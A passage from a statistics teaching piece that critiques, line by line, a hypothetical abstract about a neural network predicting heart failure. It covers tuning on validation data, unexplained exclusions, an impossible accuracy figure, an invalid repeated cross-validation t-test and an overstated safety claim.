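2. We randomly split 1,240 patients from our hospital into a training set (868) and a validation set (372).
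3. We excluded 52 validation patients with poor-quality recordings, leaving 320, of whom 80 had heart failure.
4. The best of 12 networks had an excellent AUC of 0.81 (95% CI 0.75 to 0.87).
5. At the optimal cut-off, which maximised the Youden index in the validation set, sensitivity was 80%, specificity 71% and accuracy 78%.
6. In tenfold cross-validation repeated 30 times, the network outperformed logistic regression (paired t-test, p = 0.001).
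7. The model can safely reduce the number of heart ultrasounds.

| Line | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | Sets the standard: the model must miss very few patients |
| 2 | Permits tuning: the developers held the test patients |
| 3 | Permits tuning: no date or rule for the exclusions |
| 4 | Permits tuning: doesn't say which patients decided the "best" network |
| 5, cut-off | Proves tuning of the cut-off |
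| 5, accuracy | Proves an error, but not tuning |
| 6 | Invalid test, unrelated to tuning |
| 7 | Claims more than the results support |

**Line 2.** The developers could have repeated the random split until they liked the result, or tested on the same patients many times, but nothing in the abstract shows that they did. "Validation set" might also mean tuning data, in which case the paper has no test set.

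**Line 3.** The team excluded 52 validation patients (14%). If a quarter of them had heart failure, as among the patients who were kept, counting all 13 as missed would lower sensitivity from 80% (64 of 80) to 69% (64 of 93). This is the worst case. The exclusions would be reasonable if the hospital would also reject such recordings and send those patients for an ultrasound.

**Line 4.** If the team chose the network by cross-validation within the training set, the AUC of 0.81 is a fair estimate. If it used the 320 validation patients to choose, picking the best of 12 equally good networks would inflate the AUC by about 0.02 with highly correlated errors (a correlation of 0.9) and about 0.05 with uncorrelated errors, which would put the true AUC between 0.76 and 0.79. A result just above 0.8 labelled "excellent" fits the pattern that White and colleagues found, but so do many honest results.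 The interval extends down to 0.75, which is only "acceptable" on the same scale.

**Line 5, cut-off.** The paper reports that the cut-off was chosen on the validation patients, and it gives sensitivity and specificity for those same patients. Judging by Levis and colleagues' simulations, this post hoc optimisation probably adds only about two percentage points to the reported sensitivity.

The 78% accuracy reported in line 5 is impossible at a cut-off that gives 80% sensitivity and 71% specificity. At that cut-off, the model correctly classified 64 of the 80 patients with heart failure and 170 or 171 of the 240 without it. That makes 234 or 235 correct answers out of 320, an accuracy of 73%. The 78% could be a typing error. It could also come from a higher cut-off, at which the model might correctly classify 44 patients with heart failure and 206 without it, for 250 correct answers. In that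 case, the authors have combined figures from two cut-offs without saying so.

**Line 6.** With 300 differences, a p value of 0.001 corresponds to a t value of about 3.3. Dividing that t value by 5.9 gives about 0.6, which corresponds to a p value of roughly 0.6. The network may still be better than logistic regression, but this test doesn't show it.

**Lines 1 and 7.** Relying on the model would mean sending home 16 of the 80 patients with heart failure, or about one in 12 of the roughly 186 patients with a negative result. The abstract omits the 95% interval for sensitivity, which runs from about 70% to 87%, so the model could miss up to about 30% of cases. A hospital could therefore reject the word "safely" even if every figure were honestly reported.

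A reader can ask the authors what the sensitivity is at a cut-off chosen on the training patients, which data they used to pick the network, and what results the model gave for the 52 excluded patients. The team should be able to answer in an afternoon if it kept its files. Without those answers, the paper is at most a reason to test the model on new patients.
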